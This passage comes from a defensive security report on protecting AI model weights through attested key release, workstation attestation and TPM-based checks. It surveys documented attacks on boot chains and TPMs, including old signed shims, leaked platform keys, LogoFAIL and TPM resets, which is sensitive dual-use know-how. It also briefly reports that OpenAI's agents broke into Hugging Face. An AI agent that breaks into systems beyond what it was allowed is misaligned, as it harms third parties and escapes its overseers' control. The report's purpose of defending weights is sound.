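| Key-release authority | Enforce the policy and audit it | Administration of the host or virtual machine, by default |

The design should stop an administrator of the host, the storage or the network from reading the weights. NVIDIA's threat model excludes side channels, physical attacks, flaws in the program that runs the model, a malicious image from the model provider, and a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service.

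Customers can deploy this architecture now. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* announces general availability of an edition for containers (packaged applications), and the edition for virtual machines has a validated implementation that uses attestation and key management from the security company Fortanix. The evidence for it is still modest. The configuration in NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* is a Dell server with eight GPUs, but each virtual machine gets only one. The validation showed that the machine started, passed attestation, received a test key and answered requests.

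Cloud companies run attestation and key services in production. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes a service that checks a virtual machine's TPM report and returns a token, which the customer compares with its own policy. Some cloud key services accept attestation conditions in their access policies, as Amazon's does for Nitro Enclaves, its isolated environments. Intel offers a verifier that checks Intel processors and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's service. A key server that relies on this verifier trusts both chip makers' online services as well as their chips.

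Wider use is harder to judge. A survey by the Confidential Computing Consortium and the market researcher IDC, which VentureBeat reported, found that 18% of organisations had confidential computing in production, 57% were piloting it, and 84% had trouble validating attestation. The consortium promotes confidential computing, and the figures cover all uses of it. Key release for model weights is probably a small part of that use.

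OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes AccessManager, a service that authorises employees by sending each access request to the approvers named in a policy. Access to storage that holds model weights needs approval from more than one person and expires unless renewed. GPT-4 suggested narrow roles to staff who would otherwise have asked for broad ones, and people checked the suggestions. Expiry limits what a thief gains from a stolen account, but AccessManager as described does not measure the computer that the employee is using.

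OpenAI's later publications describe the controls without naming the service. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, multi-factor authentication, multi-party approval and detailed logging as protections for unreleased weights. Attestation is not on the list, which OpenAI calls non-exhaustive. In August, after its agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, the company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had reduced standing privileges, meaning access that people or programs hold permanently. Two years earlier, its *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* had proposed something closer to key release, in which GPUs can attest and weights stay encrypted until they reach an approved GPU.

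### Who checks the key server

FLARE's designers assume that the key server is secure and leave its internal protection out of scope. Anthropic acknowledges that the decision about whether a machine is trustworthy "ultimately rests on the keyserver". A second server that attested the first would itself need attesting, so the chain has to end somewhere. In practice it ends with a hardware root of trust and a few people, and designers can choose how much the system depends on trusting those people.

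Much depends on where the key server runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places.

| Location | Advantage | Remaining exposure |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's key service | Built-in support for attestation policies | The cloud company, and anyone who takes over the developer's administrator account |
| A machine the developer owns | Outside the cloud company's control | Traffic over an outside network, and mistakes in the developer's own key storage or attestation checks |
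| Inside the same TEE as the model | The key never leaves protected memory | Difficult engineering, especially where the TEE has no lasting storage |

Using a machine that the developer owns stops an attacker from editing the policy through the cloud account, but the developer's own administrators can still edit it. The paper's claim that such a machine eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy therefore seems too strong. On the paper's interpretation, RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 effectively call for a key server inside the TEE.

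A key server can run as a confidential virtual machine with almost nothing installed, which keeps its list of reference values short. Before loading K, staff can check the server's attestation report on a separate computer that holds those values. For the program that handles the weights, Pattern Labs and Anthropic similarly recommend starting from an empty base image, adding only the libraries it needs, and letting every party read the source code. They also recommend a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. Each party can then confirm that a measurement corresponds to the code it reviewed, without trusting whoever built the image.

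Disconnecting a key server stops it from answering an attacker's requests, but only while it is disconnected. The key that authorises policy changes is better suited to staying offline permanently because administrators need it less often. In FLARE's sample commands, one private key is enough to install a new release policy or secret, so anyone who copies that key from an administrator's computer can do the same.

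**Quorums.** A quorum requires several people or servers to act together. Adi Shamir published the standard method for dividing a key in 1979. To divide D among three holders so that any two can recover it, the developer picks a random number a and computes

f(x) = D + a·x mod p

where p is a large prime number. The holders receive f(1), f(2) and f(3). In toy numbers, with D = 400, a = 123 and p = 997, the shares are 523, 646 and 769. Two points determine a line, so the holders of 523 and 769 can work out the slope, (769 − 523) / 2 = 123, and then D = 523 − 123 = 400. The holder of 523 alone learns nothing, because for every possible value of D there is exactly one line through that share.

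The holders can be people who keep shares in safes, so that K can be recovered if a key server that stores it only in memory loses power. They can also be three separately managed key servers, each of which runs its own attestation check before sending its share to the requesting virtual machine. D is then reconstructed only inside the TEE. One corrupt server reveals nothing about D, and the model can still start if one server fails. Anthropic said in 2025 that it was exploring independent key servers run by other parties, though it did not specify this scheme. The protection depends on separate management, because three servers with the same administrator protect D no better than one.

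### Updates, emergencies and outages

NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* lists the updates that call for new reference values, including those to firmware, the host kernel, the hypervisor, the GPU driver and the virtual machine image. When the image changes, someone has to capture the new measurements and get the policy change approved. After an update to the verifier or key server, operators should test both a machine that ought to receive a key and one that ought not to.

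NVIDIA also tells operators to keep the old values so that they can return to an earlier image. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of a rollback attack, in which an intruder starts a retired image with a known flaw and uses it to obtain the key. This attack is possible if the old values stay on the approved list. Operators can guard against it and still return to an earlier image by archiving old values outside the active policy and requiring a new approval to restore one.

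Vendors cause some measurement mismatches. Google Cloud's documentation lists a known issue in which GPU attestation may fail because one measurement record does not match, and says that Google and NVIDIA are working on a fix. An operator who meets such a fault has to stop using the GPUs or relax the check, and the relaxed check may well stay in place after the fault is fixed. Failures are also hard to diagnose because a locked-down virtual machine allows no logins. FLARE writes its start-up log, unencrypted, to the host so that staff can see why a machine failed to start.

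Emergency access, often called break-glass access, lets someone repair a broken system quickly, but it weakens many security designs. NVIDIA limits it to relaunching or replacing the virtual machine, which gives the operator no key and no way to log in. If the repair changes a measured component, the key server withholds production keys until someone has reviewed, approved and registered the new measurement. Without approvers on call at night, a service that needs such a repair will stay down until morning.

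When a developer suspects theft, it wants to stop all key releases. NVIDIA requires a documented authority for this and a recovery procedure. In NVIDIA's tests, a virtual machine fails to decrypt the model at startup if the developer has disabled its key. A machine that is already running has the weights in memory, so an operator must also shut it down.

When the key server is down, the rule is to fail closed, so no key is released without evidence of health. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* treats a key server outage, an expired certificate and missing revocation data in the same way. Running models should carry on, because they already have their keys. The danger is a power cut that restarts a whole site at once while the key server, or the network to it, is also down. NVIDIA leaves redundancy for the key server to the operator. Verification can also depend on NVIDIA's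 online services, and NVIDIA offers software called Trust Outpost for caching them. A site should rehearse a complete cold start, including how the key server recovers its own key.

### What a corrupt policy administrator can still do

An administrator who can edit the approved list can build an image that copies the weights out, start it on genuine hardware and add its measurement to the list. All nine reports then carry valid signatures, and the key server releases D.

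The attack path is even shorter in a cloud key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an intruder who has taken over the developer's Amazon administrator account. The intruder finds the encrypted weights in storage, identifies the key that protects them, and edits the key's policy to give themselves permission to decrypt. No TEE is involved. The paper concludes that anyone allowed to edit the policy can in effect decrypt the model.

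Published products often leave control of reference values to ordinary administrators or operators. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure*, part of the manual for the Trustee key server, shows that the reference values and release policies are settings files in the cluster that runs the service. An administrator of that cluster may be able to change them without changing the key server's software, and so without changing its measurements. In the container version of NVIDIA's architecture, the platform operator helps register reference values, although the threat model does not trust the operator with the model weights. The model's developer should therefore keep final approval of every reference value.

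The usual defence is to require a second person to approve policy changes as well as key requests. OpenAI's 2024 post describes this for its infrastructure, where nobody can merge code for deployment without approval from others. Automated checks also enforce the expected configuration, usually several times a day. They would undo an unauthorised edit within hours, but a key release takes seconds, so the key could be released first. Changing K or D afterwards does not help, because the thief can still decrypt the stolen copy of C with the old D.

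A second approver adds little if all they see is a hash. To judge it, they have to rebuild the image from reviewed source code and compare the result, which takes time that a team under pressure to restore a service may not have. Two colluding administrators, or an executive with authority over both, can defeat the two-approver rule. Key servers in separate organisations are the strongest protection available against this, but the published production systems described here do not use them.

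The remaining safeguard is the record, which would show policy version 13 where version 12 should have been. NVIDIA's threat model makes the key-release authority responsible for both enforcing the policy and auditing it, so a corrupt administrator there might be able to delete the entry. Another team should receive each entry as the key server writes it. That team should keep entries for longer than the 30-day minimum in NVIDIA's *Security and Identity Management*, a set of requirements for AI clouds, because an insider could wait 30 days for an entry to expire.

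## Deployed systems: workstations

A key server can require evidence from the machine that loads model weights, but employees usually request access from laptops. An intruder who controls a laptop can make requests in the employee's name. Before granting access, an employer's access service therefore tries to establish that the laptop belongs to the company and started with intact software. Windows PCs, Macs, Linux laptops and Chromebooks provide that evidence in different forms.

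### How each kind of workstation starts

Windows uses verified and measured boot together. Secure Boot checks the Windows boot manager, each later stage checks the next, and the TPM records the sequence. Microsoft publishes few details of the operating system's own measurements. For *TPMSpy*, Lacko and Švenda (2026) recorded every command that a Windows 11 virtual machine sent to its TPM. They saw a distinct pattern in PCRs 11 to 14 but could not check it against the documentation, which was too vague.

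In a design that Microsoft described in 2019, its security service, Defender, interprets these registers for the employer. The PC sends its attestation data to Defender, which produces a list of claims, including whether Secure Boot was on, whether debugging was off, and the hashes of the boot manager and operating system loader. Defender also gives each PC a score, which is 0 if Secure Boot is off or the TPM does not work, and 700 if the PC started with every security feature that Microsoft looks for. If the score falls between one start and the next, the employer can have Defender raise an alert, which leads Microsoft's login service to refuse the PC's user.

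An employer who watches only the score could miss an attacker who adds their own signing key to the allow list, which lets them run malicious boot software while Secure Boot stays on. The unfamiliar signer would appear in a separate field of the report, and Microsoft suggests searching that field for deviations.

Macs with Apple's own chips have no TPM or PCRs. The Eclectic Light Company's *What happens in early kernel boot on Apple silicon?* (2026) describes a boot ROM that verifies a low-level boot loader, which then verifies iBoot, the larger loader that starts the operating system. If the boot ROM cannot verify the next stage, the Mac stops and waits for a repair over USB. The low-level loader also reads the owner's security settings from a file signed by the Secure Enclave, Apple's separate security processor. The owner can relax those settings, so an employer needs to know them as well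 as the software version.

Apple's servers issue a signed certificate that, according to Apple, can list a Mac's serial number, the versions of its boot loader and operating system, its secure boot setting, and whether it allows outside code into the kernel. The certificate contains no hashes, so an employer relies on Apple's judgement instead of comparing measurements with its own reference values. In a 2022 talk, Apple argued that relying on the certificate requires trusting only the Secure Enclave and the attestation servers, which consult manufacturing records and a catalogue of operating systems.

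For routine checks, an employer can get a fresh certificate for each device only once every seven days, and otherwise receives a cached one. Apple recommends requesting attestation again after a system update, and occasionally at random to catch a compromised Mac. A failed attestation comes without a reason, because only the device could supply one and its report may be false. The employer therefore can't distinguish a network fault from a counterfeit Mac.

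On Linux, the evidence depends on how the distribution packages its kernel. Lacko and Švenda installed Ubuntu 24 and Fedora 41 to 43 with encrypted disks. By default, systemd's tools recorded nothing in the TPM after the kernel started, because they need a unified kernel image. This is a single file that holds the kernel, its settings and the first files it uses. When they switched Fedora 43 to such an image, the measurements appeared in the TPM but not in the firmware's event log. systemd keeps its own log, and the kernel's file-measuring feature, IMA, keeps another, so a verifier that replays only the firmware's log will find a mismatch with the TPM even on a healthy laptop.

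Register assignments also changed between releases. In version 251, systemd's boot menu switched from PCR 8 to PCR 12. Lacko and Švenda found that some documented measurements were missing, and they found an undocumented one that dated back to 2016. Their method compares what the TPM received with what the logs contain, so it cannot detect a program that was never measured. A company with Linux laptops usually has to run its own verifier and write its own rules. In *Remote Attestation*, Wisehart (2026) calls measuring every step on every machine in an organisation "a tremendous undertaking".

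Chromebooks are the most uniform of the four because they all run an operating system that Google controls. A read-only part of the firmware checks the updatable part, which checks the kernel. The kernel checks each block of the system disk against a known hash as it reads it. The owner can turn these checks off by switching to developer mode, which erases the user's local data. With Google's Verified Access, an employer's server sends the Chromebook a challenge and Google's service checks the signed answer, so the employer relies on the vendor here too.

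### Sealing a disk key to the start-up record

A laptop can also use its start-up record without any server. Sealing means storing a secret so that the TPM releases it only while chosen PCRs hold expected values. BitLocker on Windows and LUKS on Linux can seal the key to an encrypted disk this way. In simplified form, the TPM stores the disk key with

policy = H(list of chosen PCRs || H(their expected values))

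At the next start, the TPM recomputes the hash from the current registers and releases the key only if the result matches the original. In the earlier toy example, the laptop seals its key to a register value of 527. An altered boot loader leaves the register at 558, so the TPM does not release the key. The laptop then prompts for a recovery key, a long number that the employer should have stored elsewhere. A thief who moves the disk to another computer cannot unlock it either. However, researchers have read disk keys from the wiring between a separate TPM chip and the processor.

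The TPM cannot distinguish an attack from an update, since both change the measurements. Sealing the disk key to PCR 4 therefore locks the disk whenever the boot loader changes. Sealing it to PCR 7 avoids this but gives weaker protection against rollback.

Software can avoid most lockouts by resealing the disk key to the new PCR values before an update, if it can predict them. It can also suspend the protection for one restart, which leaves the disk key exposed in the meantime. Wisehart describes a third method, in which the TPM stores a public key instead of fixed PCR values and releases the disk key for any values that the holder of the private key has signed. If 558 is the legitimate new value, the publisher signs 558 and ships the signature with the update.

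Either the laptop or a central authority can hold the signing key. The central authority is safer, because an intruder on a laptop that holds the key might approve a malicious version. A signature stays valid after someone finds a flaw in the release it approves, so this method needs a version counter or some other way to retire old approvals.

### Device certificates in hardware

Companies have long been able to identify their laptops by giving each one a certificate. If the matching private key is stored in an ordinary file, an intruder can copy the key and certificate to another computer. A hardware-bound key prevents this because the TPM or Secure Enclave generates it and does not export it.

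The certificate server still needs proof that the key is in such a chip. Weeks (2026), in *Automated Certificate Management Environment (ACME) Device Attestation Extension*, adds that proof to ACME, the protocol that many websites use to obtain certificates automatically. On a Mac, the exchange runs as follows:

1. The employer's management service tells the Mac to obtain a certificate.
2. The Mac contacts the certificate server, which sends it a random token.
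3. The Secure Enclave creates a key pair, and Apple's servers issue an attestation certificate that includes a hash of the token.
4. The certificate server checks Apple's signature, the hash, and whether the serial number is in the company's inventory.
5. The server issues the device certificate, which the Mac can then present to the company's Wi-Fi, VPN and other services.

The same exchange can work with other evidence. An earlier draft by Weeks (2026) lists TPMs, Android and ChromeOS Verified Access as sources. The specification was still a draft in August, and it leaves others to define how attestations are verified. During the final review in spring, Aaron (2026) objected that a device might pass with an attestation that proved nothing about its claimed identity. A company should confirm that its certificate server compares the identity in the attestation with the one in the request,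 whichever draft its software follows.

Windows enrollment attestation is a related feature for Intune, Microsoft's device management service. According to petervanderwoude.nl's *Getting started with Windows enrollment attestation*, it uses the TPM to protect the private key of the management certificate and the login service's access token. It does not support virtual machines, so it does not cover employees who work on virtual desktops.

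An access service can use device certificates in several ways. Apple's *Deploy Managed Device Attestation* compares three.

| Who decides | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Management service | It withholds apps and accounts until the device's attested settings are acceptable | Other services do not see the certificate |
| Certificate server | It issues certificates only to acceptable devices, and other services just check validity | A device that later fails keeps access until its certificate expires or someone revokes it |
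| Each service | It identifies the device by certificate and asks the management service for its current state | More connections to build and keep running |

The last arrangement suits model weights best, because the service that provides them can require a recent system version even if the cafeteria menu does not. Wisehart adds a way to combine certificates with sealing. If a laptop seals its certificate key to good PCR values, it cannot identify itself after starting with altered software. The service then needs no measurements, but a bad update locks the employee out of the network as well as the disk.

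### The 2026 change of Secure Boot certificates

In 2026, Microsoft had to replace the Secure Boot certificates on millions of PCs. The Czech report *Certifikáty oficiálně vyprší už v říjnu 2026* (Centrum.cz) gives the expiry dates of the 2011 certificates. For the certificate for third-party loaders, which expired in June, Debian gives a date one day earlier than the Czech report does.

| 2011 certificate | Expiry in 2026 | What it approves |
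|---|---|---|
| Key Exchange Key | 24 June | Microsoft's changes to the allow and revocation lists |
| Third-party certificate | 27 June | Boot software from other publishers, including shim |
| Windows certificate | 19 October | The Windows boot manager |

Microsoft's Secure Boot certificates expired in June 2026 without a mass outage. Firmware generally ignores the expiry date when it checks a boot loader, and Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) had said that PCs without the new certificates would start and operate normally. These PCs do lose future protection, because Microsoft cannot sign new revocations with the expired Key Exchange Key, as Windows Report's *Microsoft Clarifies June 2026 Secure Boot Deadline as Certificate Expiration Nears* explains. If another boot loader is found to be flawed, a PC without the new key may go on accepting it,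 as many PCs did with the loaders that the BlackLotus bootkit exploited.

Microsoft installs the 2023 certificates through Windows Update. It began in January with models it had good reason to expect would handle the update, and was still adding models in September. PCs that have been in storage receive the certificates when they next connect. Others may never get them. Microsoft (2026) distinguishes PCs for which it has paused the update because of a known fault from those whose hardware or firmware cannot accept it. Kundu, in *Microsoft's Windows Secure Boot certificates just expired*, reports that Dell excluded devices whose service life ended before 1 January 2026, and that HP excluded PCs released in 2018 or earlier. Microsoft advises owners of such machines to leave Secure Boot on, since it still blocks the threats already on its lists.

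The change also affects every system that relies on PCR 7, because the register's value changes with the new certificate and again when Windows switches to a boot manager signed under that certificate. Windows has to reseal the disk key each time, and a company that compares PCR 7 with a fixed value has to accept both old and new values for months. Fakti.bg's *Windows is moving to a new version of Secure Boot* warns that a PC with the new boot manager will fail to start properly if its owner restores the old certificates.

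### What fleets report

Most published accounts come from administrators who had trouble, so they show how start-up checks fail but not how often. In July, Microsoft and 11 PC makers answered administrators' questions online. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 Secure Boot certificates have expired* (2026) summarises Microsoft's position that a request for the BitLocker recovery key is not expected during the certificate change and usually points to a firmware or PCR fault.

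Windows Latest's *Microsoft admits it can't fix Windows 11 Secure Boot problems* (2026) reports such faults on HP laptops. An administrator with a fleet of more than 7,000 found that forcing the new certificates onto test machines triggered recovery. On one model this happened every time with the newest firmware and stopped when the administrator returned to the previous release. Another administrator had a fleet of about 700 that accepted the new allow-list certificates but not the new Key Exchange Key. Neither case had a confirmed fix when the session closed. The article also reports that HP had acknowledged in May that some April firmware updates could corrupt the PCR 7 measurements, so that affected PCs asked for the recovery key at every restart.

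Faults also occur outside the certificate change. The software company Patch My PC reports that TPM attestation timed out during set-up on some HP and Lenovo laptops. It also found that clearing the TPM on some Dell machines changed the endorsement key, which it says should never happen. A server that recognises a laptop by that key would take it for a different machine. Choudhary (2025), writing for Microsoft in *Attestation readiness verifier for TPM reliability*, acknowledges that legitimate but misbehaving firmware can cause false positives that shut users out. Since version 24H2, Windows 11 can log at every start whether a PC is attestable, possibly attestable or not attestable, so that administrators can find such machines before they enforce a policy.

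There appear to be no public figures for how often PCR values change across a working fleet, what share of machines fail attestation, or what share have Secure Boot and attestation switched on. Lacko and Švenda started each tested version of one Linux system 1,000 times, but the differences they report come from new versions and settings in a laboratory. Microsoft shows each customer the certificate status of that customer's PCs (Cohen, 2026, *Assess Secure Boot status with Microsoft Defender*), but according to Centrum.cz it has not published how many PCs lack the new certificates. The figures a company sees for its own PCs may also be wrong. Patch My PC reported in February that Intune's new Secure Boot report had appeared and then been pulled because its data could not be trusted.

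The missing rate matters because a false alarm and an attack look the same to the help desk. Suppose 1% of a 7,000-laptop fleet asks for recovery keys after an update. The help desk gets 70 calls, and if one of those laptops has an altered boot loader, its owner's call sounds like the other 69. If staff read out the recovery key, the altered loader can unlock the disk. Before giving out a key, staff should check whether the laptop received the update and, if it did not, use another computer to examine its event log.

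### What a healthy start-up leaves open

An employee's laptop can pass every check in this section while an intruder uses the employee's accounts. After the employee logs in, a web service gives the browser a session token so the employee does not have to log in again for each page. A malicious program or a fake login page can capture that token, and the intruder can then use it from another computer.

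A hardware-bound certificate stops a stolen token from working on another machine if the service requires the certificate on every connection, but not if it requires it only at login. Malware on the employee's laptop can send requests through the laptop while the employee is logged in, without copying the key.

The measurements also do not show who is at the keyboard or why they act. Recent versions of systemd record each user's first login after a boot in one of systemd's extra TPM registers. This shows which accounts someone used, but an employee leaves the same entry whether they are doing ordinary work or a caller has persuaded them to approve a request. Wisehart relies on endpoint detection software, which watches running programs, to handle attacks after start-up, and notes that measured boot can prove this software was running when the machine started.

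## Laboratory attacks on start-up checks and TPMs

An intruder with a stolen session token does not need to defeat the start-up checks, but one who wants to control a machine for months has reason to. Researchers have shown ways to defeat these checks at almost every stage. Measured boot can still expose an attack that verified boot let through if an intact stage measures the attacker's code before that code runs. If the attacker takes over the measuring stage, nothing that stage records afterwards is reliable.

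### Signed boot code that is itself flawed

In July 2026 the security company ESET described 11 old versions of shim, the small first loader that Microsoft signs for other publishers. They came from Linux distributions, diagnostic tools and other products. Any machine that trusts Microsoft's 2011 third-party certificate would run them, whatever its operating system, so an attacker who can write to the boot disk can add a copy.

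Each shim also trusts other programs signed by its publisher. The number ranges from fewer than ten to nearly a hundred, and some of these programs date from 2013. Oracle's old shim accepts a build of GRUB with a command that loads unsigned code. ESET used that command to run an unsigned program while Secure Boot was on, without exploiting any memory error.

An attacker can also bypass newer protections by swapping in an old shim. After the BootHole flaw, revocations by hash and certificate took up about 10 of the 32 kilobytes that firmware typically reserves for them. To save space, shim's developers added minimum version numbers in release 15.3. Earlier shims don't check these numbers, so they can run GRUB builds that the current shim would refuse.

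ESET reported the shims in February, but Microsoft postponed revoking them once and did not do so until 9 June. Nobody knows how many other old shims still work, because public records of shim approvals began only in 2017.

Other signed programs have similar flaws:

- CERT/CC's *A Vulnerability in UEFI Applications allows for secure boot bypass* (2025), from the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, covers two Microsoft-signed tools from DTResearch. They mishandle a stored firmware setting, which lets an attacker overwrite the part of memory that controls Secure Boot's checks. Microsoft blocked 14 programs in response.
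- CERT/CC's *Vendor-signed UEFI applications found vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026) lists 12 programs, mostly diagnostic shells, signed for makers such as Acer, AMD and Toshiba. They work only on machines that trust the maker's own certificate, so the revocations have to go into lists specific to each maker. AMD declined to assign a vulnerability number because its affected products were out of support.
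- CERT/CC's *UEFI Shell module embedded in SPI Flash* (2026) describes a shell that manufacturers left inside the firmware itself. An attacker who can change the boot settings may be able to start it despite Secure Boot.

Measured boot would have recorded the old shims in PCR 4, so a verifier with a short list of approved loaders would reject the machine. A verifier that reads only PCR 7 might accept it. On a Windows PC, that verifier would find the third-party certificate where Microsoft's Windows certificate should be, but on a Linux machine the old and current shims leave the same entry.

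The embedded shell is harder to detect. It shipped with the firmware, so the known-good value of PCR 0 already includes it. The attacker's new boot entries should change PCR 1, but owners also change boot entries legitimately, so a verifier may well ignore such changes.

### Signing keys that leaked

PKfail, disclosed in 2024, refers to the test Platform Keys that manufacturers left in products they sold. In *Broken Trust*, a conference talk from the firmware security company Binarly, Matrosov and Pagani (2026) note that a private key had been on GitHub for six months. An attacker who copied it could add their own certificate to the allow list of any machine that uses that key, and then start their own loader.

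The new certificate would alter PCR 7 and the new loader would alter PCR 4, so a verifier with the TPM's values from before the attack would detect the change. But if the machine shipped with the test key, the good PCR 7 value already includes that key, so a match does not show that the key is safe. The verifier has to find the Platform Key's entry in the event log and reject known test keys. The machine stays exposed until someone replaces the key.

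Some operators avoid the shared keys. Cloudflare, which runs a large network of servers, installs its own Secure Boot keys in place of Microsoft's. An old shim signed only by Microsoft should then fail the check, but Cloudflare has to sign its own boot software.

### Parsers inside the firmware

Firmware has to read many kinds of file before an operating system is running to contain the damage from a bad one. PC makers let owners replace the start-up logo, and LogoFAIL, a set of flaws disclosed in 2023, was in the code that reads those images. Researchers fed the code malformed images and saw crashes within seconds. An attacker who already controls the operating system can store a malicious image on the boot disk, and the firmware runs code hidden in it at the next start. PixieFail, disclosed in 2024, was a similar set of flaws in the code for starting over a network, which many servers do.

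Firmware suppliers fixed both sets of flaws, but each computer maker then had to release updates for its own models. Matrosov and Pagani analysed 80,000 firmware images from roughly the past ten years. They classed about a quarter of the devices as abandoned because the makers had released no updates for two years. The average number of flaws per image is falling, yet 98% of the firmware released in 2025 contained at least one flaw they rated as high severity. Their company, Binarly, sells tools for finding such flaws, and the 98% figure depends on its own severity ratings.

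LogoFAIL can defeat measured boot as well as verified boot. Secure Boot checks programs but not the boot logo, which is data, and PCR 0 has its expected value because the firmware code has not changed. The attacker's code, delivered through the logo, runs inside the firmware before the boot loader starts. It can therefore send the TPM the vendor loader's hash, 3f9a, and start an altered loader whose hash is c71e. The event log replays correctly, so the verifier approves the machine.

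The verifier's best defence is the correct PCR 0 value, which an earlier stage recorded before the attack. This value identifies the firmware release, so the verifier can refuse every release with a known flaw of this kind, even if nobody has exploited the flaw on that machine.

### Firmware that reports false measurements

In the worst case, an attacker replaces the first code that takes measurements, so the value in PCR 0 is false too. Cloudflare describes how such firmware could load something else while sending the TPM the values that a remote verifier accepts, as in the earlier toy example, and no change to the verifier's policy helps.

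Intel's Boot Guard and AMD's Platform Secure Boot make the processor check the first block of firmware before that block runs. In AMD's version, a small security processor inside the chip does this while the main cores are still locked. The server's owner or manufacturer sets the accepted key by irreversibly burning fuses in the chip. Cloudflare tested this by installing an unsigned older version of its firmware on a protected server, which would not start until staff restored a signed version through the BMC.

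A processor's start-up check of firmware leaves several gaps. At the time of Cloudflare's account, a remote verifier had no signed evidence that the check was turned on. The company added "-sig" to the version name of signed firmware so that it could find that firmware across its fleet, but malicious firmware could print the same suffix. The check also accepts genuine firmware that contains a flaw such as LogoFAIL.

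*Sleep Attack* describes another weakness in earlier versions of Boot Guard. To save time, Intel's module skipped the firmware check on most wake-ups from sleep, so a person with access to the flash chip could change the firmware while the computer slept. Intel has since corrected this flaw, CVE-2020-8705. On some AMD processors, researchers have made the check itself fail by briefly lowering the voltage. This attack also requires opening the machine.

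### Server management controllers

Supermicro needed three rounds of fixes in a year to repair the way its BMCs check firmware updates. NVIDIA's researchers found the original flaw, which Supermicro patched in January 2025. Binarly bypassed that patch, and then the September patches. Supermicro fixed the latest flaws, CVE-2025-12006 and CVE-2025-12007, in January 2026.

All these flaws arose because the BMC was designed to rely on a table, stored in the update image itself, of the regions that the signature covered. Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, explains that an attacker could rewrite the table, keep the genuine data elsewhere in the image and put malicious code where the BMC would run it. The signature would still match. The January fixes restrict where the regions may be, so any significant change now breaks the signature.

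The attacker needs administrator rights on the BMC and may be able to use them over the network. Supermicro rates both flaws 7.2 out of 10, lists more than 120 affected boards and modules, and knows of no malicious use. Binarly thinks such implants could survive the normal wiping of a server between users. That matters for AI companies that rent whole machines, because the previous customer may have had the access the attack requires.

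Supermicro's hardware root of trust did not prevent the attack. Ivanov (2025), in *Broken Trust*, found that on one recent board it checked only the BMC's boot loader at each start, so an altered kernel ran even with the feature on. The January fix for that board runs its new check in the BMC's ordinary operating system instead of the protected environment that held the old one, so an attacker with full control of the BMC could bypass it. Supermicro also kept the same signing key on both boards that Ivanov re-examined, so old, flawed images still carry valid signatures and only the new layout rules block them.

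A verifier that reads only the server's PCRs would probably have detected nothing, because those registers may not cover the BMC's code. An external root of trust that hashes all of the BMC's flash memory, like those in NVIDIA's racks, should report a different value. The operator has to collect that report separately and compare it with a reference value.

### Attacks on the TPM

Other attacks leave the boot software alone and go after the TPM that holds the record. The table gives their requirements.

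| Attack | What the attacker needs | Equipment and time | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the wires to a separate TPM | The opened machine | $10 to $1,499 | Encrypted sessions, or a PIN |
| Resetting a separate TPM by hand | The opened machine, and the ability to start another system on it | Up to $5; under 10 minutes | A PIN, or a TPM inside the processor |
| Resetting the TPM through sleep | Administrator rights | Software only | Firmware updates |
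| Voltage faults on AMD firmware TPMs | The opened machine | Under $200; 2 to 3 hours | A long passphrase |

**Intercepting disk keys.** When a separate TPM chip releases a disk key, it usually sends the key unencrypted across the circuit board, where researchers have recorded it. Software can prevent this by using an encrypted session, in which it agrees on a temporary key with the TPM and they encrypt the sensitive parts of their messages. This protects against an attacker who only records the traffic.

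**Resetting the TPM.** The Trusted Computing Group requires the TPM and the processor to reset together, but an attacker can reset the TPM alone on a board where it is a separate chip. Bernhard Kauer had shown this on an older TPM after a discovery in 2004. Werling, Zahin and Seifert (2025), in *Not Discrete Enough*, reproduced it on a laptop and a desktop with Windows 11 and BitLocker's default settings. They started Linux from a USB stick, reset only the TPM and then sent it the measurements of a normal Windows start. The reset had cleared the register that records measurements, so the replayed ones gave it the same value as a normal Windows start, and the TPM released the disk key.

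Secure Boot allowed the Linux system to boot because it had a valid Microsoft signature. PCR 7 recorded the different certificate, but the reset erased that record. Encrypted sessions do not help, since the attacker's own software can open one. Firmware passwords are easy to clear, according to Werling and colleagues, and hiding the event log would only slow an attacker down. A PIN stops the attack, because the TPM then requires more than the right register values.

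The same trick would work against a remote verifier, which would receive a fresh, genuine signature over good values. However, the signed report includes a count of TPM resets, so a verifier with a record of the server's restarts could detect an extra reset.

**Resetting during sleep.** This attack threatens remote attestation more directly because the attacker need not touch the machine. A TPM loses power when a computer sleeps, so the operating system must first tell it to save its registers. In *A Bad Dream* (2018), Han, Shin and colleagues altered the operating system to skip this step. Under the older TPM 1.2 standard, a TPM with nothing to restore stops working until the next restart. The 2.0 standard left the response largely to the firmware, and on some machines the TPM came back with empty registers. The altered system then replayed healthy measurements from an earlier event log.

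*BitLeaker* (Black Hat, 2019) reports the same flaw, CVE-2018-6622, in TPMs that run as firmware inside the processor. Each board maker had to issue its own firmware update to fix it, so an operator should check old models individually. Turning off sleep mode prevents the attack, and servers seldom need to sleep.

A firmware TPM has no exposed wires to the processor, but its secrets are only as safe as the processor's protected environment, where it runs. In *faulTPM* (2023), Jacob, Werling and colleagues used short voltage drops to run their own code on the security processors of AMD's Zen 2 and Zen 3 chips. They extracted a secret unique to each chip and used it to decrypt everything the TPM had stored.

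PCR values don't protect against this attack, because the attacker decrypts the secrets without asking the TPM to release them. With a stolen attestation key, the attacker could also sign any register values on another computer, as with keys that researchers have taken from processor TEEs, and a verifier would not detect it. AMD cannot repair the affected chips with an update.

### PINs, and which kind of TPM to choose

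A PIN is useful because the TPM limits wrong guesses. After 32 failures, Windows allows one attempt every ten minutes. Jacob and colleagues estimate that a four-digit PIN would last about 3.5 days on a sound separate TPM but half a second on a broken firmware TPM. A 20-character password would last about two years even on the broken one. These estimates assume that the disk software mixes the PIN into the encryption, as BitLocker does. At the time, systemd's tool relied on the TPM alone to check the PIN, so breaking the TPM exposed the disk key directly. Jacob and colleagues proposed a fix to its developers.

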